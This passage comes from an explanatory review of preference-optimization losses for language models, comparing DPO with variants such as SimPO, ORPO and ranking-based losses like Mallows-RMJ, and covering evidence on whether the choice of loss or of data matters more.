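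LiPO and *Ordinal Preference Optimization* do not include a Mallows loss, and RCPO does not include LiPO-λ or NDCG, so it is unknown whether Mallows-RMJ would beat the other losses that give most weight to the top of the ranking. These losses all also differ from DPO in how strongly each pair affects training, so comparing them directly would be more informative than comparing their separate gains over DPO.

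### Does the loss matter when everything else is equal?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares twenty pairwise methods in one program, so that only the loss differs. The methods include IPO, SimPO, AlphaPO, FocalPO and a hinge loss. Li used each one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on pairs of the model's own answers to school maths problems, with five random seeds.

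No method was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. Li used a strict threshold because testing twenty methods makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. The best variant, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead of DPO but missed the threshold. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. With five seeds per method and a spread of about 2 points between DPO runs, the study could easily have missed a gain of a point or two, so it is stronger evidence against large improvements than against small ones.

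The order of the methods also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9% and IPO with 81.4%. SimPO scored well partly because the model it trained wrote answers in the format the test expected. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap between the best and worst of five training methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5 on harder maths problems.

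Li's study covers maths, not chat, and contains no multinomial logit or Mallows loss, so it does not directly contradict the RCPO results, but it makes it less likely that any new loss has a large general advantage. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) supports this with a smaller comparison, in which four alternatives to DPO, including IPO, did not consistently beat it at writing product reviews in the style of particular users, and some did noticeably worse.

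No independent team appears to have repeated the RCPO experiments, or tried Mallows-RMJ on human rankings or on a much newer model. The three models that Tang and Feng trained date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger starting model might write five good responses, which would make them harder to rank and might change which loss works best.

### What developers use

Pairs remain the usual format. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference-based alignment because it is simple and efficient, and notes that there are many public datasets of pairs. Its experiments kept the DPO procedure fixed and varied the data. A smaller mixture, selected using reward scores and quality ratings, outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks. For a developer with a working DPO set-up, improving the pairs may therefore be safer than replacing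 the loss.

Developers often reduce rankings to pairs. Tang and Feng recount that OpenAI collected rankings of several responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, and split them into all possible pairs to train its reward model. Academic studies more often score several responses and keep only the best and worst.

Research on full rankings continues, mostly where computers can easily produce the rankings. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the Plackett-Luce form of DPO to ranked chains of generated video captions. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) builds on RCPO by combining ranked feedback with alternatives to the KL penalty. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), the policy generates new responses during training, several automatic checks compare them, and the loss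 treats the comparisons as a single ranking event.
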